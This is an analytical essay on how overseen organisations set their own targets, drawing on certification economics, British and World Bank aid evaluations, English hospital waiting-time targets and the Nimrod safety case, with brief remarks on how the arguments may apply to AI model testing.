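Sceptical readers might solve the problem without the overseer's help. If they assumed the worst of every organisation with an easy target, the best organisations would choose hard targets to set themselves apart. The next best would then have to follow, until only the worst had easy targets. Economists call this unravelling. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces the argument to work on sellers who can prove the quality of their goods, and notes that it assumes every seller knows that quality. If some sellers do not know it, sellers can hide bad results by claiming to have no results, as in the model by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz. This exception may well apply to AI, since companies often test a model because they do not know how dangerous it is.

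Readers may also rely on a certifier, which may gain from a low standard. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri assumes a monopoly certifier that can discover a product's quality and chooses how much to reveal about it. The seller already knows the quality, but buyers do not, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) note in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* that Lizzeri also assumes a flat fee, which does not depend on the result.

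A simple case shows why such a certifier may reveal very little. Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly between £0 and £100, and the products are worth nothing to their sellers. If the certifier publishes exact values, it earns most by charging £25. Sellers with products worth more than £50 pay the fee, and the rest sell uncertified for £25, the average value of the remaining products. The certifier earns an average of £12.50 per seller. If it instead gives every applicant the same certificate, certified products sell for £50, the average value of all products. Every seller will then pay almost £50 for a certificate if buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless. The certifier earns about four times as much this way, although it tells buyers nothing.

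In Lizzeri's result, the certifier sets a minimal standard when some products are not worth selling, because it has to screen them out.

Certifiers that depend on their reputations can still set low standards, because fear of being caught discourages false reports more than low standards. Reputation is nonetheless a common reply to this argument, and Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, observes that people generally assume certifiers have a profit motive for giving accurate information. Lizzeri's certifier never lies, so it could have a spotless record for accuracy and still issue certificates that give buyers almost no information.

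Lizzeri's result depends more on two other assumptions, that the certifier has no competitors and that quality is fixed. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers can choose how good to make their products, a certifier leads them to make better ones, and the certifier's best policy may reveal anything from partial to full information. Since AI companies can make their models safer, this later analysis may fit them better.

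A pass-or-fail certificate is not in itself evidence of self-interest. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) consider a certifier whose sole aim is to inform the public. If certification is voluntary and costs money, sellers of middling products may avoid a certifier that publishes exact scores. A pass-or-fail certificate attracts more of them, so the public may learn more overall. Only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries gave exact or finely divided grades, whereas all five compulsory labels did. Harbaugh and Rasmusen accept a referee's point that governments may be more likely to make a label compulsory when quality is easy to measure.

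The level of the standard is a better sign of the certifier's motives. When quality is evenly spread, the public-spirited certifier would set the standard in the middle of the range, where it separates good products from bad ones. Lizzeri's certifier would set it as low as it could while still persuading buyers to trade.

An overseer can benefit from a pass even if it charges no fees. A funder's staff may have designed the project they are reviewing, in which case a failure would also reflect badly on them. Buch and colleagues describe the incentives of World Bank staff and of officials in borrowing governments as similar and reinforcing. But a regulator or funder may suffer more from a disaster it failed to prevent than from a bad report, which gives it a reason to want demanding targets. That reason is weaker if the disaster is unlikely or would come after the people responsible have moved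 on.

### Which premises the argument needs

The argument holds only if the organisation can influence its target and the overseer does not reward difficulty. A funder with its own information could impose a hard target whatever the organisation wanted, although it might still impose an easy one for its own reasons. If the rewards for harder targets were large enough to make up for the extra risk, as in the last column of the table, a self-interested organisation would choose the hardest one.

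If all targets earn the same reward when met, an organisation will prefer the easiest one as long as passing is better than failing, whatever the penalty for a miss. This is true even for a contractor on a single project, where success cannot lead to a harder target in the next round. The same is true if the overseer has no interest in a pass but lacks the time or expertise to judge how hard a target is. More time and expertise would not help much if the overseer also preferred not to know how hard the target was.

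## What aid agencies found when they examined their targets

Aid agencies record who set their targets, how reviewers checked them and how many projects met them, so some of these premises can be compared with what happened. Reviewers in Britain and at the World Bank, which lends to the governments of developing countries, found that organisations often shaped the targets they were judged by, and that hardly anyone asked how difficult those targets were. It is harder to establish whether the targets were easier as a result, and some of the evidence suggests they were not.

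### Contractors and the British aid department

ICAI's 2015 review drew on interviews, 44 earlier ICAI reports, and documents from 18 programmes, 16 of them chosen at random from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Rwanda. DFID, the British aid department at the time, often settled a programme's logframe after hiring the contractor. The contractor therefore had significant influence over the indicators and targets by which DFID would later judge it, and an incentive to be held accountable only for results it could control. ICAI observed that logframes tended to become descriptions of activities.

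In ten of the 18 logframes, the top row had the opposite fault: its impact statement was too ambitious for the programme to have much effect on it. One education programme in Rwanda was supposed to bring about "a knowledge economy based on a skilled workforce", which ICAI thought would take at least a generation. Promising this carried no risk, because nobody was going to hold the contractor to it.

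DFID staff in Pakistan told ICAI that they lacked the information and commercial expertise to choose reasonable targets for suppliers. Yet 71% of the contracts DFID issued centrally in the year to September 2013 tied part of the payment to performance, usually to outputs. Some contractors said they had sometimes concentrated on people who were easy to reach, rather than on the poorest, to hit their output targets.

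Much of this evidence comes from interviews and the reviewers' own judgement. ICAI did not count how many targets were easy, and it thought most of the 18 logframes were well formulated. Its findings show that contractors had motive and opportunity to choose safe targets, but not how often they did so.

TradeMark Southern Africa, a DFID programme, claimed to have met 83% of its targets, but ICAI found that it had fully met 21%, partially met 39% and fallen severely behind on the other 40%. Even counting the partially met targets, the total was only 60%. The gap is better evidence that DFID did not look closely at what contractors told it than that the targets were easy, because a programme with easy targets would have had little need to exaggerate. ICAI found similar problems in several other areas, including nutrition and security. It suggested that staff had too little time for field visits,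 and that pressure to spend their budgets could give them a reason to overlook problems.

DFID's own country offices erred in the other direction. In a review of the aid budget for 2011 to 2015, they competed for money by forecasting the results they could achieve. The government was increasing aid and wanted them to be ambitious. Some of the forecasts were unrealistic, and the offices had to lower them. In 2011 the Pakistan office cut its targets by 18% and the Nepal office by 23%. These offices faced something like the rising rewards in the payoff table, because a bigger promise could bring a bigger budget and they could revise it later. So organisations do not always prefer easy targets, and may promise too much if they receive the money before they have to show results.

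DFID's published targets for the whole aid programme varied in how informative they were. One was to reach 20 million young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women with nutrition programmes, and a child counted as reached after a single deworming tablet, whether or not the child was any better nourished. Another was for 40 million people to be "supported to have choice and control over their own development" by 2015. ICAI called this target extremely vague, and DFID reported reaching 85.8 million people by 2013–14. But DFID had also promised to save the lives of 250,000 newborn babies, a target it would not have published if it had cared only about a good report, and by 2013–14 it reported saving only 64,000.

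Some indicators could fall when things improved. DFID counted the schoolchildren it supported by taking its share of a country's education budget and claiming the same share of the pupils. In Pakistan's Punjab province, it urged the government to spend more on schools. When the government did so, DFID's share shrank and it had to report fewer children.

### Form and function at the World Bank

Buch and colleagues counted targets, but only for projects that strengthened environmental institutions, such as forest agencies and water utilities. They took 250 World Bank projects that ended between 2003 and 2009 and had spent more than a tenth of their money on this work. They extracted 826 targets from the project reports and classified each as form, action or function. Form targets cover whether a body, law or policy exists, or how it is organised. Action targets cover what an agency did, such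 as training people. Function targets cover results, such as fewer days of severe air pollution. Three research assistants classified every target separately and all agreed on 72% of them. One of the researchers settled the rest.

| Type | Example | Number | Met by the end of the project | Still met later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Ghana's environment agency has an office in each of the ten regions | 285 | 76% | 97% |
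| Action | Argentina regularly updates its inventory of forests | 161 | 77% | 95% |
| Function | Share of its water that Senegal's water company cannot account for | 380 | 70% | 59% |

Function targets were the largest group, at 46% of the total, so the Bank and its borrowers counted more than laws and offices. But slightly more than half of the targets could be met without any improvement in the environment or public services. In the invented health project, training 300 nurses would be an action target and reducing deaths would be a function target.

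The World Bank's rules did little to restrict the choice of targets. Bank officials told the researchers that their own teams negotiated the targets with ministries, project by project. Earlier research had found that the Bank rewarded its staff mainly for getting loans approved and paid out, which gave them a reason to prefer targets that looked feasible.

Governments benefit from meeting targets in different ways, depending on how much they need aid. The Bank's International Development Association (IDA) lends to the poorest member countries on easy terms, and its formula for allocating money takes account of how past projects performed. A poor government can therefore expect more money if it meets its targets, whatever their type. Richer borrowers usually aren't subject to such a formula, and according to Buch and colleagues they benefit mainly when voters and investors notice better services.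 The theory therefore predicts that governments that depend on aid will choose fewer function targets.

The data fit this prediction. Targets were about 20 percentage points less likely to measure function if IDA financed the whole project than if the government borrowed on ordinary terms. Three other measures of dependence, including income per head, gave similar results.

A more innocent explanation is that poor countries have fewer institutions, and have to create an environment ministry before they can ask whether it reduces pollution. The researchers controlled for whether each country already had a national environment ministry, and for how long, and then did the same for environmental laws. The results hardly changed, which weakens the innocent explanation but does not rule it out. A country may have had a ministry for ten years and still have no laboratory to test river water, in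 which case building one is a sensible first target.

Buch and colleagues then tested their models on 454 targets from 79 projects that the Bank approved between 2009 and 2011, without adjusting the models to fit the new data. All four models predicted the type of target better than chance, and the measures of aid dependence helped them do so. In the first set of projects, governments with more income from natural resources had chosen more function targets, but such income did not help predict the choices in the second set.

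Whether the Bank's environment board was responsible for reviewing a project was a better predictor than aid dependence. Projects that went through that board had far fewer function targets. The researchers had expected this because they thought borrowers care less about purely environmental projects and are more likely to comply only superficially. The findings may therefore not carry over to health or education, where governments have their own reasons to want results.

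The argument also requires form targets to be easier to meet, and the evidence for that is mixed. Projects met 76% of their form targets and 70% of their function targets, a small difference for officials to base a strategy on. The gap would probably be wider if teams had chosen targets at random, because a team is more likely to accept a function target it expects to meet, and it can also set the number low. The gap was much larger after the projects ended. The researchers searched official documents, news reports and other sources in 2013 and found new data on 347 of the targets. Nearly all the offices and laws were still in place, but only 59% of the function targets still held. A reader who learned in 2013 that Ghana's environment agency still had its ten offices would have learned little about whether the agency protected the environment.

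The study did not directly test how informative form targets were. That would require comparing agencies that did their jobs well with agencies that did them badly. Data were also missing for more than half of the targets after the projects ended, and failures may have been harder to trace than successes.

The study helps distinguish drift from targets that were easy at the start. If years of reporting had pushed teams towards easier targets, function targets should have become rarer over time, but the models show no such trend. Governments that relied on aid chose fewer function targets throughout, which suggests that the incentives affected their choices from the beginning. However, the models would not detect a function target that stayed in the logframe while its number became less demanding. Buch and colleagues published a version of the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in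 2017.

### Ratings that depend on meeting the target

A low number can make any type of target easy, so reviewers also need to ask how the number was chosen. When a World Bank project ends, its team reports on the results, and the Bank's own evaluators, the Independent Evaluation Group, check the report and issue the final ratings. In *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* (2021), the evaluators acknowledged that neither they nor the Bank's managers often scrutinised whether targets were appropriate, which their method did not require. Bardasi confirms in *Are measurement practices delivering an accurate picture of World Bank performance?* that they assessed only whether a project had achieved its targets, and adds that project reports rarely explained how teams had set or revised them.

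The evaluators examined 707 objectives from 268 projects that aimed to strengthen institutions. They compared how each project had measured its success with the average rating for achievement, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| How the project measured the objective | Share of objectives | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 7% | 2.0 |
| Outputs only, or anecdotes | 53% | 2.6 |
| Indirect effects only, such as shorter journeys | 28% | 2.8 |
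| More directly, such as the time taken to issue a licence | About a third | 2.7 |

Some objectives fall into more than one row. Projects without any indicator received lower ratings, but among the rest, the quality of the measurement made almost no difference. A team that counted training courses could expect about the same rating as one that measured whether the ministry worked faster, so teams have little reason to take on the extra work and risk of a better measure.

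The evaluators also studied 340 targets from projects with either very high or very low ratings. Projects with high ratings on every objective had met or exceeded 97% of their targets, and projects with low ratings on every objective had met or exceeded 47%. This comparison overstates how informative the targets are, because the ratings depend heavily on whether projects met them and because it leaves out all the projects in between. Without correcting for these problems, the figures give a likelihood ratio of about a half, so learning that a project met a target would halve the odds that it belonged to the low group rather than the high one. That would make an average target far more informative than Test A.

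The 47% also reflects well on the evaluators. They sometimes gave a low rating to a project that had met its targets, in some cases because the targets measured the wrong thing or because there was evidence that the team had deliberately set them too low. The evaluators could therefore recognise easy targets, but their method did not require them to check for them.

Other signs are harder to interpret. Of the original targets that projects fully achieved, 27% were hit exactly. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group considered this implausible and a reason to doubt the data. Some exact results must be legitimate, since a project with money for ten clinics will build ten. Others might come from the ratchet effect, if managers stopped once they had met the target. Many targets also started from a baseline of zero. A target of reaching 50,000 people, up from zero, shows the size of the project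 but not how many people needed help or would have received it anyway. But zero baselines were more common in low-rated projects than in high-rated ones, so they were not a reliable way to get a good rating.

The 2021 review also examined why the share of projects that evaluators rated moderately satisfactory or better rose from 79% in fiscal year 2019 to 88% in 2020. Either drift or better projects would produce such a rise, and ratings that compare each project only with its own targets can't be used to distinguish the two. The evaluators found no sign that they had become more lenient. They also reported that the share of projects with good monitoring had risen from 25% to 59% in ten years.

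The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group had suspected that teams were taking fewer risks, and tested this by comparing education and transport projects with earlier ones in the same country. In education, 82% of the projects that added many new and difficult activities did at least as well as the earlier ones, compared with 64% of those that changed little. The group concluded that high ratings did not appear to be a sign of risk aversion. This counts against the simple explanation that teams get good ratings by repeating what is safe. It is weaker evidence about targets, because teams mostly added new activities where the earlier project had gone well, and a risky project can still have a cautious target.

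The same evaluators had earlier classified the objectives of 989 projects rated in fiscal years 2017 to 2020. According to BetterEvaluation's *Outcome classification*, 72% of ordinary investment projects aimed for fairly immediate benefits, such as better access to a service. Only 26% aimed one level higher, for results such as higher farm incomes, and 1% aimed for broad effects on well-being. The evaluators thought that teams might be choosing objectives they could achieve and measure before the project closed, because their ratings depended on doing so. But projects with higher objectives did not get significantly lower ratings. Any teams that aimed low to protect their ratings may not have needed to, though the teams that aimed higher may have been the ones with good reason to expect success.

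### Ratings and what happened in the country

If targets are informative, countries where projects earn high ratings should do better afterwards than similar countries where projects earn low ones. *Minding the Gap* (Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon, 2023) looked for this pattern in the ratings that eight aid agencies had given their own projects since the 1990s. It covered health, education, energy, water and sanitation, and public financial management, using a national result for each, such as the share of children in primary school or of people with electricity.

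They first estimated how these results varied with the amount of aid, allowing for income and other differences between countries. More aid went with slightly better results. For instance, doubling education aid per head went with a rise of 8 percentage points in primary enrolment. They then added the average project rating, weighted by project size. If good ratings meant good projects, the ratings should have helped to explain which countries improved. The ratings helped only for public finances, where higher ratings went with higher tax revenue, and not in the other four sectors.

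Other researchers who tried to explain why some projects get better ratings than others had accounted for no more than 30% of the variation. Goldemberg and colleagues offer a possible reason in a footnote. They point out that if every project defined its objectives to get the highest rating, ratings would not correlate with anything about the project or the country.

The same thing can happen when projects sometimes fail. Suppose a well-run health service can probably get prompt help to about 75% of the newborns who need it, and a badly run one to about 45%. Each sets a target that it has an 85% chance of meeting, perhaps 68% for the first and 38% for the second. Over many such projects, about 85% of each kind of service will meet their targets. The likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that a service met its target gives a reader no evidence of which kind it is. Ratings would show no link to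 the quality of management, even though good management saves many more babies.

This example could arise without anyone behaving badly. ICAI itself advises aid agencies to set objectives that are realistic for the country, and a target of 38% may be hard for a weak health service to meet. Such a target could help the service's own managers but would be useless for comparing one service with another. The footnote describes an extreme case. Ratings are somewhat related to country and project characteristics, so teams evidently do not fully adjust their targets for them, and some of the unexplained variation must come from luck or inconsistent rating.

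According to the footnote, World Bank evaluators do not ask whether a project would have met its objectives without the Bank. They could therefore fail to notice that a target like the 300 nurses was easy.

An obvious objection to the main finding is that many projects had other goals. An education project may improve teaching without bringing more children into school, and a successful project in two districts may hardly affect national figures. Goldemberg and colleagues reply that the amount of aid was related to these same national results. If even some of the projects were meant to improve those results, the ratings should have carried some information, unless the ratings of the other projects happened to cancel it out.

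The reply is reasonable but too strong. Irrelevant projects can add enough noise to hide a weak signal without cancelling it exactly. When the researchers counted only education aid from the eight agencies whose ratings they had, they could no longer detect an effect of the amount of aid on enrolment either. A method that misses the effect of the money might also miss the information in the ratings. The study is therefore good evidence that ratings are a poor guide to national progress, but weaker evidence that they contain no information about the projects themselves.

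The researchers also trained computer models on 1,311 World Bank projects to predict whether a country's results five years after a project ended would be better than expected, and tested them on another 146. The best model ranked a more successful project above a less successful one about 70% of the time. The wording of the final reports improved the predictions, but the ratings did not. The reports apparently contained information that was lost when evaluators reduced them to a single number. The gap between ratings and results was widest for large loans, particularly in countries with weak institutions. The researchers describe this gap as a measure of how far ratings "have been gamed", although wars and recessions could also make later results differ from a fair rating.

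### Where targets did some good

None of these reviewers wanted to abolish targets. ICAI credited DFID's drive for measurable results with focusing the department and its partners more consistently on delivery and tightening accountability. Staff working on nutrition valued having their results regularly put before the minister. After DFID published a target for women's and girls' access to security and justice, staff no longer had to argue for attention to women's interests, and the department's programmes changed noticeably. Even a target that is a poor measure can have this effect, because people learn from it what their superiors care about.

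British aid also seems to have done better than its targets might suggest. ICAI gave one of its two higher marks for impact in 63% of the reviews in which it rated impact, but it suspected that staff increasingly achieved results in spite of the systems for managing them. If so, committed staff may have done good work that their targets did not record.

English hospitals are a useful comparison because they did not choose their main target. The government set a maximum wait for planned treatment, published each hospital's waiting times and imposed strong sanctions on managers whose hospitals did badly, a policy that became known as "targets and terror". The limit was 18 months in 2000, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, an article from the health economics research organisation OHE. The government reduced it in stages to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, a stricter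 schedule than a contractor negotiating its own logframe would probably have proposed.

*Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health system but did not adopt England's policy of waiting-time targets. Scotland gives an idea of what would have happened in England without the targets, and most aid ratings lack such a comparison. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. The University of Bristol's summary of the research, *Do Waiting time targets work?*, reports that shorter waits, which the policy did not target, also fell. If hospitals had merely moved patients who were close to the limit ahead of everyone else, the shorter waits should have become longer.

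However, the official figures counted only the time after a hospital put a patient on the waiting list. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), a blog post, describes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waiting times fell drastically in those years, but patients' total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer having tests and consultations before the hospital put them on the list. This may not have been deliberate, since some patients need more tests than others. But a hospital could also meet the limit deliberately by putting patients on the list later.

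The two findings are compatible. The comparison with Scotland covers the years after 2001, when the longest waits were well over a year and hospitals may have had plenty of room for real improvement. By 2006 the limit was six months, and further cuts may have been harder. Late listing may also account for part of the earlier gains.

Because the target was set from outside, English hospitals could not ask for an easier limit, but they still had some control over what counted as waiting. Some managers at a hospital for military veterans in Phoenix, Arizona, went further. According to Healthcare Economist, they believed that they could meet their waiting-time target only by keeping a second, unofficial list. An auditor could have exposed that by comparing the two lists, but late listing is harder to catch because every date in the official record may be correct.

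## Reporting for accountability and evaluating to learn

Reporting for accountability lets a funder or regulator check whether an organisation did what it promised, and reward or penalise it. Evaluating to learn means finding out what works and why, so that people can do better next time. Many organisations expect one set of reports to serve both purposes. The official waiting times in England showed whether a hospital had kept within the government's limit, but a manager who wanted patients to get treatment sooner would also have needed to know how long patients spent on tests before they joined the list.

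Suppose the health service in the invented district finds that 50% of the newborns who need help get it within a minute, against a target of 70%. The funder needs that figure to hold the service to account. The service needs it too, and also needs to know which clinics are slow and whether the cause is broken equipment or poor training. The same clinic records could supply all of this if nurses record the times honestly. But if the service loses funding for missing the target, a nurse who took three minutes has a reason to write down one, and her manager has a reason not to question it. So accountability and learning conflict mainly over what happens to people who record bad news, and less over what to record.

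### How logframes fail in use

Gasper found two habits that made logframes useless for learning. The first is box-filling, in which staff put relevant-sounding information in each cell of the table without checking that one level would lead to the next. An official of Britain's aid ministry wrote in 1994 that staff did this mostly at the last minute, to get a project funded. By then they had usually designed the project, so the table could not improve it.

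People filled in the assumptions column worst. It comes last, and they were tired by the time they had worked through all the indicators. Some wrote "proper implementation", some repeated the project's own hypothesis and some left it blank. In the invented logframe, the assumptions are that trained nurses stay in their posts and have working equipment, which somebody could check. If the planners had written "proper implementation" instead, nobody would have known what to look for if babies still did not get help.

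The other habit is never revising the table, which turns it into a "lock-frame". Germany's technical cooperation agency, GTZ, had tried to improve on the American logframe by adding workshops in which the parties analysed a problem together, but its staff still came to treat the finished table as a blueprint. Changing it looked like admitting a mistake, and required new approvals from superiors and another appraisal.

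Gasper traces this rigidity to a lack of trust. A funder that does not trust a project's managers holds them to every level of the table, especially the lower ones, because impact is hard to demonstrate. Yet the activities and outputs at those levels are often what a project most needs to change as it learns. If nurses forgot the technique within months, the health service might do better to replace half its 20 courses with regular practice in the clinics. A funder that insisted on 20 courses would record the change as a failure.

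This account relies on agencies' internal reviews, other published work and interviews, and it does not measure how common the two habits were. Gasper thinks the logframe can help people who use it flexibly and with skill, and many people at GTZ said it had made objectives clearer. He also mentions that some charities in developing countries kept one set of goals for themselves and others for their funders. This in effect separated the two purposes, but the charities told their funders less than they knew.

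### Self-evaluation at the World Bank

The World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016) provides better evidence about how staff behave. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group studied how teams prepared the end-of-project reports that the Bank has required since 1976. It interviewed 110 managers, staff and consultants, choosing report authors at random and most of the others for their roles. It also held workshops, some with a game that simulated a project, and examined samples of reports and correspondence.

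The reviewers concluded that staff approached self-evaluation with a "compliance mindset". Of the people they interviewed, 78% said they had no incentive to be candid or had an incentive not to be. Among Bank staff, 60% said worrying about ratings and whether the evaluators would disagree with them made them pay less attention to learning. Some managers told authors to propose a lower rating than the team thought right, because a later downgrade would look bad.

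Interviewees may blame the rating system for their own lack of interest in learning, and the evaluators were studying a system they helped to run, which is partly why they hired outsiders to code the interviews. The documents are less open to these doubts, and they support the interviews. In 60 project reports, the reviewers found solid evidence for only 18% of the lessons and no supporting evidence for about half. They also read 74 substantive replies that Bank departments had sent after the evaluators reviewed their reports. All but two disputed a rating, and eight mentioned learning, six of them to defend the original report.

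Economists hold that one instrument cannot achieve several goals, and the reviewers concluded that it was unrealistic to expect one system to fully serve project management, accountability and learning. Part of the difficulty was timing, because teams had to report within six months of a project's end, and by then they had already prepared the follow-on project. Among the reports that evaluators finished reviewing in fiscal year 2015, the most common year of project approval was 2006, so many lessons were about designs that were nine years old. Accountability also required a report on every project, whereas a system meant for learning would have concentrated on the projects that offered the most lessons.

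However, half of the people interviewed said they had learned something from the process. In 2014 the Bank's governance specialists held a "boot camp" where they discussed project reports in depth and added what they remembered but had not written down. So a system designed for accountability can produce some learning, and the claim is too strong if it means that one system can't serve both purposes at all. A more convincing version is that the more a rating matters to the people who supply the information, the less candid they are likely to be.

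Separating learning from accountability does not guarantee candour either. World Bank staff valued the Bank's impact evaluations, which estimate what a project changed by comparing the results with what would have happened without it. Teams chose whether to have one, and the evaluators did not rate it. But teams that volunteer are probably keener to learn than the rest, and the Bank found that some staff were unenthusiastic or obstructive when a study found no effect.

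In the blog post *Self-Evaluation and Learning*, Heltberg, the review's lead author, recommended "safe spaces" where teams could discuss problems away from public scrutiny, and more evaluations on subjects that teams choose themselves. Both would make it easier for teams to admit mistakes, but also easier to hide them from the people paying for the project.

### Are the most measurable programmes the least useful?

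Accountability may also affect which projects an agency takes on. Natsios (2010) argues in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* that the more transformational an aid programme is, the harder it is to measure. Natsios, a former head of USAID, says the auditors, lawyers and budget officials who oversee American aid want results they can count, so agencies deliver vaccines and food and neglect the slow work of building institutions and persuading governments to change policy.

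Natsios bases much of this on his own experience, but he also draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who classified government agencies by whether managers can observe what staff do and what results from it. Managers can run an agency by numbers if they can observe both, as in an office that pays pensions, but not if they can observe neither, as in diplomacy. Wilson warned that managers who run an agency by numbers may neglect whatever is harder to count. Natsios thinks reformers tried to turn USAID into an agency run by numbers, although much of its work was unsuited to that.

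He also reports that health programmes, which are relatively easy to measure, grew from about 6% of the American aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for democracy and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% without Iraq and Afghanistan.

These figures are consistent with a preference for measurable work, but Natsios himself offers another explanation: health programmes are popular and have no organised opponents, while political reform threatens powerful people. Budgets also do not show which programmes do more good. Wilson's theory explains why managers might neglect work that is hard to measure, but it does not imply that such work is more valuable.

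One of Natsios's examples better supports a narrower claim, that demands for early results may do more harm than measurement itself. USAID helped build a network of basic health clinics in Afghanistan, and its health staff warned him that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008, deaths among children under five had fallen by 26% since the fall of the Taliban. This was institution building, and its results could be measured, but not soon enough for officials who wanted them quickly.

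### Control from headquarters and judgement in the field

Ratings can help to show whether tight control harms projects. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, compared more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. He expected that agencies that fear their parliaments or boards would control field staff tightly, because they need numbers to report. He also expected this control to do the most harm where conditions change quickly, because field staff know things they can't easily prove to headquarters. For instance, staff who sense that a minister is about to lose his job may start working with his officials instead.

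Honig could not observe control directly. He gave each agency a score for autonomy from 0 to 1, based on international surveys of how donors behaved, such as whether they used the recipient country's own financial systems and how predictable their funding was. He measured unpredictability with an index of how fragile each state was. In simplified form, his model is:

project rating = b₁ × unpredictability + b₂ × (unpredictability × autonomy) + other factors

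The first coefficient, b₁, was negative, so projects did worse in unpredictable countries. The second, b₂, was positive, so the drop was smaller if the agency had more autonomy. The model predicts that ratings on a six-point scale would fall between a country about as stable as Armenia in 2014 and one about as fragile as Nigeria, by more than half a point for the least autonomous agency but only about 0.06 points for the most autonomous.

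Each agency rates projects by its own standards, so Honig compared each agency's results in difficult countries with its results in easier ones. This comparison does not show which agency does better overall. He found no sign that autonomous agencies had picked more promising places or kinds of work, and the result held when he controlled for whether project staff or independent evaluators had given the rating.

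But nine agencies is a small sample, and the ratings have the weakness described in the last section. If agencies with more freedom also set easier targets in fragile countries, their ratings would stay high even if their projects did worse there.

The finding also depends on the task. *The Power of Letting Go* (Honig, 2019) analysed a larger set of more than 14,000 projects and found that the advantage of field control came from work that is hard to measure. The advantage was clear for projects to improve the management of a country's transport, but not for projects to build roads. Honig favours targets, and even payment by results, where an agency can verify from a distance that it is getting what it wants, as with roads or vaccines.

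Honig illustrates the difference with two mid-2000s projects to improve local government in South Africa. USAID sent trainers to hold sessions on set topics and counted attendance. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them decide what to work on. USAID met its targets, but staff thought little had changed, and one told him that they were counting "bums on seats". A municipal manager who had received both training and an adviser from USAID did not remember that the agency existed. DFID's project only partly succeeded, but the South African government used it as a model for a national programme.

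The comparison is at best suggestive evidence about targets, because a resident adviser might achieve more than a visiting trainer under any system of reporting. But it does show how USAID could fully meet a target for attendance and learn almost nothing about whether local government had improved. According to ICAI, DFID's own contractors tended to describe activities in their logframes, so an agency with a good deal of autonomy does not necessarily pass it on to its contractors.

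### What USAID evaluated

USAID's records suggest it seldom checked whether such work had any effect. Grady (2026), in *Unbundling Accountability & Impact for the Next Generation of U.S. International Development*, reports that the agency completed 213 evaluations of its democracy and governance programmes between 2016 and 2022, of which 19 were impact evaluations. Grady advised USAID on these programmes from 2020 until the US government shut the agency down in 2025. He says that each programme had a single plan for monitoring, evaluation and learning, which in practice served mainly to check that contractors delivered what they had promised. Contractors therefore concentrated on completing outputs, a problem he calls the "output trap".

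The other 194 evaluations may still have been useful. Grady says many evaluations ended up helping contractors improve a programme without establishing whether it worked. Learning had displaced accountability for results, the reverse of what the World Bank's staff complained about. Other evaluations tested for effects that no single programme could have had. One looked for a change in a country's overall rule-of-law score and found none, although the programme had helped thousands of people get free legal assistance.

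Grady proposes a separate system for each purpose. A funder that wanted to make a government more accountable would evaluate all its programmes in the country together against that aim. It would judge a programme meant to raise voter turnout only on turnout, using an impact evaluation. The contractor could first try several methods without promising any of them in advance, and random audits would check that it had done the work it reported.

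The contractor would then gain nothing by continuing to hold useless courses. But somebody would still have to decide how large a rise in turnout to expect, and a contractor with influence over that decision could ask for a small one. Impact evaluations also need a comparison. A funder can compare turnout in districts with and without a programme, but if it reforms a country's supreme court, there is no second court to compare it with. Grady's proposal is therefore more promising for programmes that run in many places at once than for reforms of a single institution.

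### A safety case that became paperwork

Engineers have had similar trouble with safety cases, documents that use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades.

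The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod not long before the accident. It was meant to find dangers like this one, and Haddon-Cave thought that a careful job would have prevented the accident. But BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading the reports properly, and everyone could record the task as complete.

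According to Haddon-Cave, the exercise became a matter of ticking boxes because the people involved already assumed that the Nimrod was safe, as it had flown for 30 years. Less paperwork and more freedom to use their judgement would not have fixed this, because their judgement was the problem. They needed someone from outside who was willing to read the analysis and ask why so many hazards were still open.

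### The case for fixed targets

Supporters of fixed targets can reply that giving people freedom to learn also lets them judge their own work. DFID's advisers in South Africa set their own goals and reported on their own performance. By Honig's account most of them used this freedom well, but an official in London with only their reports might not have been able to tell which advisers were good and which were merely persuasive. Honig himself warns that field staff may be biased, mistaken or working for their own benefit, and calls reliance on their judgement a second-best strategy.

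Fixing the target beforehand also makes it less likely that a lucky result will count as success. Suppose the health service tracks ten unrelated indicators, each with a 20% chance of improving for reasons that have nothing to do with its work. If it can choose its goal afterwards, it has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of finding at least one that improved, compared with 20% if it has to name the goal at the start. An improvement in an indicator named at the start is therefore much better evidence that the service did something useful than an improvement in one chosen afterwards.

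Learning can also become an excuse. A health service that reached 50% might report that it had learned how few nurses work at night, and that 45% would have been a more realistic target than 70%. This may be true, and a funder that never accepted such an explanation would end up with a lock-frame. But a service that had run its courses badly could say the same thing, and the funder can't tell which service to believe unless somebody checks the explanation.

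The World Bank found some evidence that outside checks keep people honest. Its evaluators did not review staff's reports on advice and research for governments, and staff reported that 92% of this work had satisfactorily achieved its objectives. The reviewers thought some of these ratings were unrealistically high. Advice may be easier to deliver than a loan project, so the figure does not show how much difference checking makes. But several interviewees said the evaluators kept the system honest, even though many resented them.

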